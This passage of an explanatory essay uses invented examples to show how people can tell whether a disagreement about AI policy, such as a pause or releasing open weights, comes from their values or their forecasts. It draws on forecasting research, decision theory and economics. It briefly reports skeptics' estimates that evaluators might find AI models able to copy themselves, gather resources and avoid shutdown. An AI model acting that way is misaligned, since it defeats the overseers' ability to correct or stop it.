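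To find the real effect of a pause, we can compare the same 1,000 futures with and without one. With a pause, 76 end in catastrophe (30 percent of 200, plus 2 percent of 800), compared with 112 without. So pausing lowers the risk from 11.2 to 7.6 percent, or by 3.6 percentage points.

Statisticians write the first kind of probability as $P(C \mid \text{pause})$ and the second as $P(C \mid do(\text{pause}))$, where $C$ is a catastrophe. If $s$ stands for whether warning signs have appeared, then

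$$P(C \mid \text{pause}) = \sum_s P(C \mid \text{pause}, s)\,P(s \mid \text{pause})$$

$$P(C \mid do(\text{pause})) = \sum_s P(C \mid \text{pause}, s)\,P(s)$$

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Warning signs appear in 75 percent of the futures with a pause but in only 20 percent of all futures. The second formula gives the right answer as long as the warning signs come before the decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the danger.

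The same problem affects prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. Its prices implied an 18 percent chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4 percent if it didn't. Dynomight thinks it more likely that the bettors expected a no-fly zone to lead to fighting between NATO and Russian planes. But they may have thought that only aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would take other dangerous steps too. Similarly, a government that paused AI development might have secret evidence of danger, so a forecaster who heard of the pause would raise their estimate of the risk even if they thought pausing helped.

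In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that this defeats futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let such markets guide decisions. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that there are remedies. Organizers can let people who know what the decision-makers know take part, and can announce the time of the decision just beforehand. They can also use prices that apply only if the decision is random. Dynomight agrees that randomizing works but points out that it is costly, since someone really has to make some decisions at random. Nobody is going to toss a coin over whether to pause AI, but a questioner can ask people to imagine it:

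> Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a coin toss decides whether the United States and China halt the training of more capable AI models for two years. The world up to that morning is the same either way, and the result is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. How likely is each outcome on the list if the coin lands heads and the halt begins, and how likely is it if the coin lands tails and development continues under existing rules?

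This wording keeps the past fixed and lets the future vary. The common instruction to assume "all else equal" can lead people to also hold fixed the things that the policy would change. If Ben thinks a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead, his forecast should include that effect.

A pause decided by a coin toss would have little public support, and companies might evade it more than one that followed a frightening accident. If the real proposal is to pause once certain warning signs appear, both cases in the question, with and without a pause, should include those signs. In the table, this changes the effect of a pause from −3.6 points to −10.

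### Breaking the effect into steps

Few people can say straight away how many points of risk a policy would add or remove. It is usually easier to describe how the effect would come about and estimate each step. Suppose Ana and Ben do this for one way in which releasing a model could lead to a misuse catastrophe by 2050. The numbers are again invented:

| Step | Without release | With release, Ana | With release, Ben |
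|---|---|---|---|
| A group tries to kill at least a million people | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| If it tries, it gets a weapon that could do this | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| If it gets the weapon, the attack defeats the defenses | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| All three happen | 4% | 6% | 4.5% |

Ana's effect forecast is +2 points and Ben's is +0.5. They agree on how much release would help attackers, and disagree only about whether it would also help people developing defenses. Without the steps, they might have spent their time arguing about attackers.

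The product covers only one route to the outcome, so they need to add the others and then compare the total with their direct guess. If the steps give +2 and Ana had guessed +8, she has either left out a route or had little basis for her guess.

Recording paths that offset each other is useful even when they nearly cancel out. Suppose Ana thinks a pause would lower the risk of takeover by four points by giving safety researchers more time, and raise it by three by helping a less careful rival. Her net forecast is −1 point. Someone else might also forecast −1 because they expect a pause to do very little. If the rival then agreed to pause too, Ana's forecast would change to −4, while the other person's might not change.

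Each step needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it has happened. Setting these is difficult even for professionals. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on a 2023 collaboration between people who disagree about that risk. They asked whether AI would by 2030 cause an event that kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one ten times worse. They then had to define "cause". AI drones in Ukraine wouldn't count, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without AI, but a terrorist's bioweapon would count if AI had made it much more dangerous. In doubtful cases, an event would count only if more than 80 percent of a panel believed that it would not have passed the threshold without AI developments after 2022.

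Even a slow loss of human influence can have a checkable sign. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about what would change their minds on extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done any of several things, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1 percent of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. When writing such questions, the team looked for cases that would produce a false yes or a false no. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events instead of milder, more probable ones, and Ana and Ben should watch for this habit too.

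Even a good rule can't settle a forecast of what a policy would change. Only one of the two futures, with the policy or without it, will happen, so nobody can observe the difference between them. But researchers can test some of the steps in the forecast, such as whether people with access to the model get further in building a weapon than people without it.

Each forecast also needs a range for the effect itself. Ana may put the risk of misuse between 2 and 10 percent without release, and between 3 and 13 percent with it. She may still be confident that release would add between one and three percentage points, because most of her uncertainty is about how dangerous the world is in either case. Subtracting one range from the other would instead suggest an effect anywhere from −7 to +11 points.

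### Finding the questions worth answering

Ana and Ben can't investigate every step, so they need to know which answers would matter most. The Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind both studies, uses two measures. Value of information is how much the answer to a question is expected to move one person's forecast. Value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

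Both start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

$$KL(a \,\|\, b) = a \log_{10}\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_{10}\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

It is based on the log score, which rates a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If $a$ is the right probability, then $KL(a \,\|\, b)$ is how much someone who said $b$ could expect to gain by switching to $a$. Let $U$ be the outcome that people ultimately care about and $C$ an earlier event that bears on it. Then

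$$VOI = P(C)\,KL\big(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,KL\big(P(U \mid \neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

where $\neg C$ means that $C$ doesn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25 percent. This person thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening, and would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent if it did and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The two divergences are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would provide 0.244. The question is therefore worth about 5 percent of the most that anyone could learn.

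Because the formula weights each answer by its probability, a question can score low even if one answer would change a forecast a lot. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes skeptics who would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if testers found that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave that finding only about a 1 percent chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

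Informative forecasting questions are scarce. McCaslin and colleagues had eight forecasters rate how informative some of their new questions were, alongside popular ones from forecasting websites. The best new question, about AI causing mass deaths and governments responding badly, scored 6.3 percent of the maximum, and the best popular one scored 0.3 percent. Eight people are too few for a reliable ranking, but the ratings suggest that the most popular questions aren't the most informative.

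For two people, $A$ and $B$, the institute first measures the gap between their forecasts in both directions:

$$D(a,b) = KL(a \,\|\, b) + KL(b \,\|\, a)$$

Value of discrimination is the present gap minus the gap they should expect once they know the answer:

$$VOD = D\big(P_A(U), P_B(U)\big) - \Big[\bar p\, D\big(P_A(U \mid C), P_B(U \mid C)\big) + (1-\bar p)\, D\big(P_A(U \mid \neg C), P_B(U \mid \neg C)\big)\Big]$$

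Here $\bar p$ is a compromise between their two estimates of how likely $C$ is. Its odds are the square root of the product of the two estimates' odds.

In the institute's example, Alice is 99 percent sure that AGI will arrive, and Bob gives it 1 percent. Alice puts the chance of doom at 60 percent whether or not it arrives. Bob puts it at 60 percent if AGI arrives and 0.4 percent if it doesn't, or about 1 percent overall. Their present gap is 1.28, which would vanish if AGI arrived and grow to 1.53 if it didn't. The compromise probability of AGI is 50 percent, so the expected gap is 0.77 and the value of discrimination is about 0.51. But neither of them believes that probability. Alice expects the gap to nearly close, while Bob expects it to widen. The score is therefore useful for ranking questions, but it isn't a prediction either would make. It can also be negative if people would interpret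 the same news in opposite ways.

Both measures use ordinary conditional probabilities, because they are about what people would learn from an event. One question in *Roots of Disagreement* asked about a six-month pause. A high score for it would mean that a pause would be informative, not that it would be effective. Since the institute chose total risk as its $U$, a question may score well but have nothing to do with a policy's effect.

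Decision analysts use "value of information" in another sense, to mean how much better a person's choices would turn out with the information. In Doss-Gollin (2026), *Value of Imperfect Information*, a perfect rain forecast is worth $3.50 to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because it cuts the expected cost from $5 to $1.50. This sense may be more useful in a policy dispute. Suppose Ana and Ben think release is equally likely to add one point of misuse risk or three, and a test would show which. Both still expect release to lower the risk of concentration by three points. With Ana's original weights, release is worth +5 if it adds one point of misuse risk and −15 if it adds three. Without the test she opposes release, and with it she would support release half the time and gain 5, so the test is worth 2.5 to her. For Ben, release is worth +25 or +15, so he would support it either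 way. The test is therefore worth nothing to his decision, although it would change his forecast as much as hers.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The best evidence on how well people forecast these risks comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts predicted dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. On average, the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent.

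Karger admits that nobody knows how to elicit such low probabilities well. Scoring the forecasts doesn't help much, because if one person says 0.1 percent, another says 1 percent and nothing happens, the outcome barely shows which forecast was better. Forecasting a policy's effect can be even harder, since the policy might only lower a risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

People may also forecast differently when nobody can check their answers. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views in the tournament. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The paper suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their views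 when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. A sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also fit the data, although it is harder to explain the mistakes about other people's forecasts that way. An experiment that scored some people and not others on the same question would be stronger evidence.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring as a way to reward care on questions that nobody can check. Top forecasters try to predict each other's judgments, including judgments of how much a policy would reduce a risk. This gives them a reason to think hard, but it also rewards them for repeating any mistake they all share.

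By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
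| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so Ana and Ben would benefit from collecting estimates from several people on each side.

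Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so neither Ana nor Ben can settle the argument by showing that people on their side have the better record. The errors matter most when a forecast of a policy's effects depends on how fast AI improves. Someone who decided in 2022 that releasing a model was safe because dangerous capabilities were decades away has good reason to revisit that reasoning.

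### Ignorance and probability

With so little evidence, some analysts doubt that people should give single probabilities at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and only partly from chance. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Going by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, so Lohn puts the "belief" in a star at 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6, and the gap between the two numbers measures ignorance.

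An expert on AI could likewise split 100 percent among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics put the risk at about 0.1 percent and the worried group put it at 25 percent. Lohn shows that both groups could assign the same 0.05 percent to evidence for a catastrophe, if the skeptics assigned 49.95 percent to evidence against it and the worried group assigned only 0.15 percent. They would then disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the two groups to split their beliefs this way, so this is only a possibility.

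It also depends on how Lohn converts evidence into a probability. If the ignorance were split equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same numbers would become about 25 and 50 percent. The method also matters when combining experts' views. When one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain, their combined belief is 32 percent if the rest of each view is ignorance, but 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule, if the rest is evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method can produce strange results, and that people may be less accurate with belief and plausibility because they have had less practice with them.

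The main reason to use probabilities anyway is that someone has to decide. If Ana said only that release might change the risk of misuse by −7 to +11 points, the value of release by her weights could be anywhere from +85 to −95. The company will still either publish the model or withhold it, and withholding it out of ignorance is as much of a bet as publishing it. Karger argues that people who make policy rely on forecasts whether or not they state them, and that a stated number gives others something to disagree with.

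Lohn doesn't want to abolish probabilities either, but recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the outcome will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Ana and Ben can ask the same about an effect. If both say that release would add two points of misuse risk, but Ana is relying on a dozen experiments and Ben on a hunch, they will get the same result from the formula today, but Ben should change his number more than Ana when the next experiment comes out.

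## Computing whether values or forecasts drive the disagreement

Once Ana and Ben have each supplied weights and forecasts, arithmetic can show whether the weights or the forecasts explain their opposite verdicts. The verdicts alone can't show this because each weight is multiplied by a forecast to calculate a policy's value. Someone who thinks an outcome is half as bad, but expects the policy to change its probability twice as much, gets the same result.

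Suppose Carla and Dan both support a two-year pause. Their numbers are invented, like all those for Ana and Ben below:

| | Weight of AI takeover | Change in takeover | Weight of never having advanced AI | Change in never having it | Value of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 100 | −1 | 10 | +4 | +60 |
| Dan | 25 | −4 | 40 | +1 | +60 |

Carla thinks a takeover would be ten times as bad as never having advanced AI. Dan thinks a takeover would be less bad than never having it, but he expects a pause to greatly reduce the risk of takeover and to be very unlikely to become permanent. A poll would record both as supporting a pause. If a study then convinced them that a pause lowers the risk of takeover by only one point, Carla's result would stay at +60, but Dan's would drop to −15 and he would no longer support the pause.

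### The identification problem

Economists had the same difficulty inferring people's beliefs from their bets. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband has a paralyzing illness and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her, her indifference implies a chance of only 75 percent.

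Watching her make more choices of this kind wouldn't help. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability she really gives to a state of the world $s$, and $u_s$ her utility in that state. An observer who wrongly attributes the probabilities $\tilde\mu(s)$ to her can still predict every choice perfectly by also attributing to her the utilities

$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\, u_s.$$

If the observer's guess is half the true probability, for instance, doubling the utility cancels the error. Decision theorists call this the identification problem, and it arises whenever utility may depend on the state. Leonard Savage, who laid much of the theory's foundation, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious but chose to tolerate it for the time being. The usual workaround is to assume that money is worth the same in every state.

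That assumption is hardest to believe when one of the states is a catastrophe. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election and that his victory would be so disastrous that she would no longer care about money. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would get it wrong. A bet on human extinction is an even clearer case, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

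Tsakas's own solution is to have people bet instead on a "proxy", something they don't care about once they know the outcome. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has a 50 percent chance of getting the drug instead of a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he recovered, she has no stake in which one he got, so her bets on that should reflect what she believes. Suppose her bets imply a 60 percent chance that he got the drug if he recovers and a 30 percent chance if he doesn't. These figures average to the known 50 percent only if she gives recovery a probability of two thirds.

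It would be hard to find a good proxy for an AI takeover. But Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence about preferences that go beyond actual choices, and Ana's and Ben's answers about imaginary lotteries and coin tosses provide some. Those answers may be rough or insincere, but even a sincere verdict on a pause can't show whether values or forecasts drive their disagreement.

### The swap test

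The swap test recomputes one side's verdict with the other side's forecasts, and then with the other side's weights. Suppose Ana and Ben, after more thought, give these numbers for releasing a model:

| | Misuse | Takeover | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast (points) | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Ben's forecast (points) | +0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Ana's weight | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Ben's weight | 20 | 100 | 80 |

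Ana's value for release is −(10 + 20 − 3), or −27. Ben's is −(2 + 0 − 32), or +30. They differ in both their forecasts and their weights, and an onlooker who heard Ben talk about tyranny might well put the dispute down to his values, since he gives concentration more than twice Ana's weight. The two missing combinations show otherwise:

| | Ana's forecasts | Ben's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | −27 | +10 |
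| Ben's weights | −22 | +30 |

Release comes out negative with Ana's forecasts and positive with Ben's, whichever person's weights we use. Each of them would therefore change sides after adopting the other's forecasts, but not after adopting the other's weights. Two new calculations are enough to test both people, because Ana with Ben's weights is the same combination as Ben with Ana's forecasts.

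(A combination of this kind can also be useful in its own right. A patient deciding on surgery may want to use the doctor's forecasts and their own view of which outcomes they could live with.)

Swapping Ana's and Ben's forecasts one or two at a time shows which to discuss first. No single forecast of Ben's would change Ana's mind. She would support release if she accepted his forecast about takeover and at least one of the other two, but accepting his forecasts about misuse and concentration would leave her at −10. Ben would turn against release if he accepted Ana's forecast about concentration and one other, but accepting hers about misuse and takeover would leave him at +2. To persuade Ana, Ben should discuss whether a released model could help AI systems take over, even though his own main concern is tyranny.

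How far each result is from zero matters as well as its sign. If Ben expected release to add 0.1 points of takeover risk instead of none, Ana's weights with his forecasts would give exactly zero, and Ben might easily be that unsure. They should therefore repeat the test with the high and low ends of each range they gave. If a sign keeps changing, they don't yet know what drives their disagreement.

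### What the four patterns mean

When Ana opposes a policy and Ben supports it, the two mixed results can have four patterns of signs:

| Ana's weights, Ben's forecasts | Ben's weights, Ana's forecasts | What drives the verdicts | What to argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | Forecasts | Forecasts |
| − | + | Weights | Values |
| + | + | Ana opposes only because of both her weights and her forecasts | Whichever Ana is readier to reconsider |
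| − | − | Ben supports only because of both his weights and his forecasts | Whichever Ben is readier to reconsider |

If the verdicts follow the weights, new evidence can still end the dispute by revealing a milder trade-off, as in the first example about Ana and Ben. But the evidence would have to surprise both of them, since neither would change sides on learning that the other's forecasts were right.

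When both mixed results have the same sign, there is no good answer to whether the dispute is about values or forecasts. In the first example, Ana gives misuse a weight of 10 and concentration 5, and Ben gives them 5 and 10. If Ana expects release to add three points of misuse risk and remove one of concentration risk, while Ben expects it to add two and remove three, Ana's result is −25 and Ben's is +20. Combining either person's weights with the other's forecasts gives −5. Replacing either Ben's weights or his forecasts with Ana's therefore reverses his verdict, but neither replacement reverses hers, so the result of testing only one person depends on which person is tested.

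In that situation, Ana can persuade Ben by winning the argument about either forecasts or values, while Ben has to win both to persuade her. That makes an agreement to withhold the model easier to reach, but it doesn't make withholding it right.

### A swap test in climate economics

Economists did something similar after the Stern Review of 2006, a British government report led by Nicholas Stern that called for sharp and immediate cuts in carbon emissions. William Nordhaus, who favored modest cuts that would grow over time, attributed the difference to the weight the Review gave to future generations. It discounted their welfare by 0.1 percent a year, while his model started at 3 percent. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus put the Review's rate into his model and changed nothing else. The model's best carbon price for 2005 rose from $17.12 to $159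 per ton of carbon. The Review's figure was $311, so this one change accounted for about half of the gap in dollars. Nordhaus couldn't say what explained the rest, because the Review had used a different model.

He then kept the low discount rate but changed how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, so that the model again matched observed returns on capital. The price fell back to $19.55. How much an extra dollar counts for a rich person is also partly a value judgment, so swapping only the discount rate can produce a set of values that neither side holds. It is therefore safer to swap a person's whole list of weights first, then try single items.

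In *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy*, Espagne, Perrissin Fabert and colleagues (2012) used one model to test all eight combinations of Stern's and Nordhaus's assumptions about the discounting of future welfare, how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and how fast emission cuts get cheaper. With all three of Nordhaus's assumptions, the carbon price rose from $5 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2010 to $14.50 in 2130. With Stern's, it rose from $45 to $103. Replacing only Nordhaus's discounting with Stern's raised Nordhaus's prices to between $36 and $95, close to Stern's.

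Emission cuts followed a different pattern. In every combination with Stern's fast technical progress, the world cut all its emissions by 2100. In every combination with Nordhaus's slow progress, it had cut no more than 55 percent by 2130. So the value judgment mattered most for the carbon price, but the forecast of technical progress mattered most for the path of emissions. Espagne and colleagues didn't reproduce the original results exactly (with Nordhaus's assumptions, they get about half of what he recommended), but the contrast is large enough to hold anyway. Similarly, two people might disagree about whether to pause AI because of their values, and about how long a pause should last because of their forecasts.

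### Splitting the gap into shares

Ana's result for release is 57 below Ben's, and it is natural to ask how much of that comes from forecasts and how much from values. An exact split exists. Using superscripts for the two people and bars for the average of their numbers,

$$V^A - V^B = -\sum_i \bar w_i\,(\Delta p_i^A - \Delta p_i^B)\; -\; \sum_i \overline{\Delta p}_i\,(w_i^A - w_i^B).$$

The first sum multiplies the differences in forecasts by the average weights, and the second multiplies the differences in weights by the average forecasts. For concentration, Ben's forecast is 0.3 points lower than Ana's and the average weight is 55, so the difference in forecasts contributes −16.5. His weight is 50 higher and the average forecast is −0.25, so the difference in weights contributes −12.5.

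| | From forecasts | From weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | −8 | 0 |
| Takeover | −20 | 0 |
| Concentration | −16.5 | −12.5 |
| Total | −44.5 | −12.5 |
| Share of the gap | 78% | 22% |

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 to compare death rates. One population may have a higher death rate than another because more of its people are old or because people of the same age die more often, and her method measures how much each contributes. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately used regressions to split wage gaps in a similar way, into a part due to differences in characteristics such as schooling and a part due to differences in pay for the same characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later one.

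Averaging is one of several methods, and the others divide the gap differently. If we value the differences in forecasts at Ana's weights, forecasts account for −37 of the gap and weights for −20, so values account for 35 percent. If we use Ben's weights, forecasts account for −52 and weights for −5, so values account for only 9 percent. A third method starts from Ben and measures the effect of each difference on its own, which gives −52 for forecasts and −20 for weights, plus an interaction of +15. The two differences overlap because Ben both cares more about concentration and expects release to do more about it.

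Researchers on wage gaps have argued for decades about whose numbers to use as the reference. *The choice of reference group can reverse conclusions in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition* (2026) finds no consensus and notes that some papers report results for both groups. Ana and Ben could likewise report that values account for somewhere between 9 and 35 percent of their disagreement, which describes what they know better than the single figure of 22 percent.

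### Matching the two scales

A second problem, specific to values, is that Ana's and Ben's weights don't share a unit the way death rates in two cities do. The 78 percent therefore depends on both of them happening to give takeover a weight of 100.

They could just as well have started by giving concentration a weight of 30. Ben's weights would then be 7.5 for misuse, 37.5 for takeover and 30 for concentration, in the same ratios as before. His value for release would be +11.25, the forecasts' share of the gap would fall to 74 percent, and the weights' share would rise to 26 percent. The description of the disagreement would change even more, from Ben seeming to care more than Ana about concentration to Ana seeming to care more than Ben about misuse and takeover, although neither would have changed their mind.

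In this dispute, forecasts account for more of the gap than values do, however we match the two people's scales. In the dispute where both mixed results were −5, the larger share depends on how we match them. Forecasts account for 54 percent of the gap if we match the scales so that both people give misuse the same weight, and 46 percent if we match them on concentration. Someone could therefore choose a scale to support either the claim that the dispute is mainly about facts or the claim that it is mainly about values.

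The swap test doesn't have this weakness, because rescaling Ben's weights never changes a sign.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for matching people's scales by adjusting them until they all have the same variance, on the ground that this most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. Applied to Ana's and Ben's weights, with "none of these" counted as zero, the rule would shrink Ben's by about 9 percent and barely change the shares. But an equal say is a standard for making decisions together, and meeting it doesn't establish that Ana considers a takeover as bad as Ben does, which the shares would require. The shares are best used for comparing parts of a dispute, for example to see that takeover accounts for more of the forecast gap than misuse does. The swap test should decide what the dispute is about.

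### When the forecasts are the same

Suppose Ana and Ben follow the result of their swap test and spend a month on the forecasts. They read the same experiments, question the same experts and settle near the middle, agreeing that release would add 0.3 points of misuse risk and 0.1 of takeover risk, and remove 0.3 of concentration risk. With their weights unchanged, Ana now values release at −(6 + 10 − 9) = −7, and Ben values it at −(6 + 10 − 24) = +8.

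They still disagree, but now only about values. This is consistent with the swap test, which covered only the case where one of them adopts the other's forecasts entirely. If they meet somewhere between, the result depends on where. As all three forecasts move together from Ana's numbers to Ben's, Ben starts to support release after 42 percent of the way, and Ana only after 73 percent. If the evidence leads them to agree on a point before 42 percent, they will both oppose release, and beyond 73 percent they will both support it. Between those points, they will agree on the forecasts but still have a dispute about values, which their disagreement over the facts had hidden.

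A break-even value shows what that dispute is about. It is the weight or probability at which the policy's sign changes, and to find it we set the value of the policy to zero and solve for the number in question. With the shared forecasts, the break-even weight for concentration is

$$w^*_{\text{conc}} = \frac{20 \times 0.3 + 100 \times 0.1}{0.3} \approx 53.$$

Ana's weight of 30 is below this threshold and Ben's 80 is above it. Since a takeover has a weight of 100, they can now ask whether lasting rule by a small group would be more or less than about half as bad as an AI takeover. They don't have to agree on an exact weight. If Ana came to think it was 60 percent as bad and Ben still thought 80, they would both support release.

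The same calculation shows why the difference in weights mattered so little before. With Ana's original forecasts, the break-even weight for concentration is 300, so release looks bad to anyone who thinks concentration is less than three times as bad as a takeover. With Ben's, it is 5, so release looks good to almost anyone who minds concentration at all. The two weights, 30 and 80, both lie between 5 and 300, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the verdict under either set of forecasts.

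We can also calculate break-even values for forecasts. If Ana and Ben keep the shared figures for misuse and takeover, Ben supports release as long as it reduces concentration risk by more than 0.2 points, while Ana requires a reduction of more than 0.53 points. A new study that raised the estimated reduction from 0.3 to 0.4 points would change neither verdict, but one that raised it to 0.6 would end the dispute because Ana would then support release too.

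### Agreement for opposite reasons

People can also agree about a policy while disagreeing about both what it will do and what would be good. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) describes a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbor. Some hope that foreign goods and people will sweep away the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring this about. The others want to preserve that way of life, and expect the bridge to bring too little traffic to disturb it. Mongin argues that an international organization willing to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat their unanimity as a reason to build it. At least one group is wrong about what will happen, and will regret the bridge if it is built.

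*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) has an example closer to lawmaking. Two camps want opposite results from a vote on an amendment, but both support requiring a two-thirds majority because each believes more than two thirds of the voters are on its side.

Suppose Carla and Dan agree about a pause and also about releasing a model. Carla mainly fears misuse, and thinks release will help defenders more than attackers but will also help governments build tools of control. Dan mainly fears concentration of power, and expects release to spread power but also to lead to more attacks.

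| | Weight of misuse | Weight of concentration | Change in misuse | Change in concentration | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10 | 2 | −1 | +2 | +6 |
| Dan | 2 | 10 | +2 | −1 | +6 |
| Average of their inputs | 6 | 6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −6 |

An official who wanted to respect both Carla and Dan might average their weights and average their forecasts, which gives a result of −6. The official would then withhold a model that both of them want released. This happens because averaging the inputs gives the mean of all four combinations of weights and forecasts, including two that neither person holds. Carla's weights with Dan's forecasts give −18, as do Dan's weights with Carla's forecasts, and these outweigh the positive results from each person's own weights and forecasts.

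The swap test is therefore worth running on allies. Carla and Dan would each turn against release if good evidence showed that the other's forecasts were right, so settling the question in favor of either would end their coalition.

Averaging causes trouble in ordinary disputes too. For Ana and Ben's original numbers, the average of their two results is +1.5, in favor of release, while the result of their average weights and forecasts is −2.25, against it. (The first figure also depends on how we match their scales.)

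A more sophisticated formula does not remove the conflict. Mongin describes a theorem about an observer who forms a single set of probabilities and utilities from those of a group, and who always prefers what everyone in the group prefers. If the members' probabilities and utilities both differ enough, the observer has to copy one person's probabilities or utilities, and under a stricter version of this unanimity rule no such observer can exist. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a related result for observers who can treat people's beliefs more flexibly. They still have difficulty respecting unanimity without ignoring someone.

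One response is to respect unanimity in fewer cases. Mongin considers a rule that binds the observer only when people agree about both probabilities and utilities, which avoids the theorem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes a similar restriction, to agreements among people who share tastes. Under either rule the official could withhold the model from Carla and Dan, but it is less clear whether the official should. Mongin's argument is about what a policy adviser has reason to believe is best, and he doesn't think spurious agreement undermines the authority of a democratic vote. If Carla and Dan are voters who know each other's reasons and still want release, the official would need a better justification than an average to overrule them.

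Even real agreement about probabilities can mislead someone who averages them. In Mongin's example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 percent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, that is, zero or two. Both answer 10 percent, so the average is 10 percent. But each would have said 90 percent after drawing a black ball, so both must have drawn a white one, and the correct probability is 100 percent.

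Pooling forecasts often makes them more accurate, as it did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but the urn example shows that it can fail badly when each person knows something the others don't. If the two people in that example told each other their answers, they would both know that the number was even. Ana may have seen an unpublished test of the model, and Ben may know how a government plans to use it, so they should exchange their evidence and revise their forecasts before anyone averages them.

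## Open weights: misuse against concentrated control

The public argument over open weights intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivaled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open models by American companies. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) recounts that industry leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, responded with the open letter in favor of open weights. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, according to Masnick (2026), leaving Anthropic as the only major developer that hadn't. Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so both sides have money at stake, but their claims are still worth checking one at a time.

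### The case for restriction

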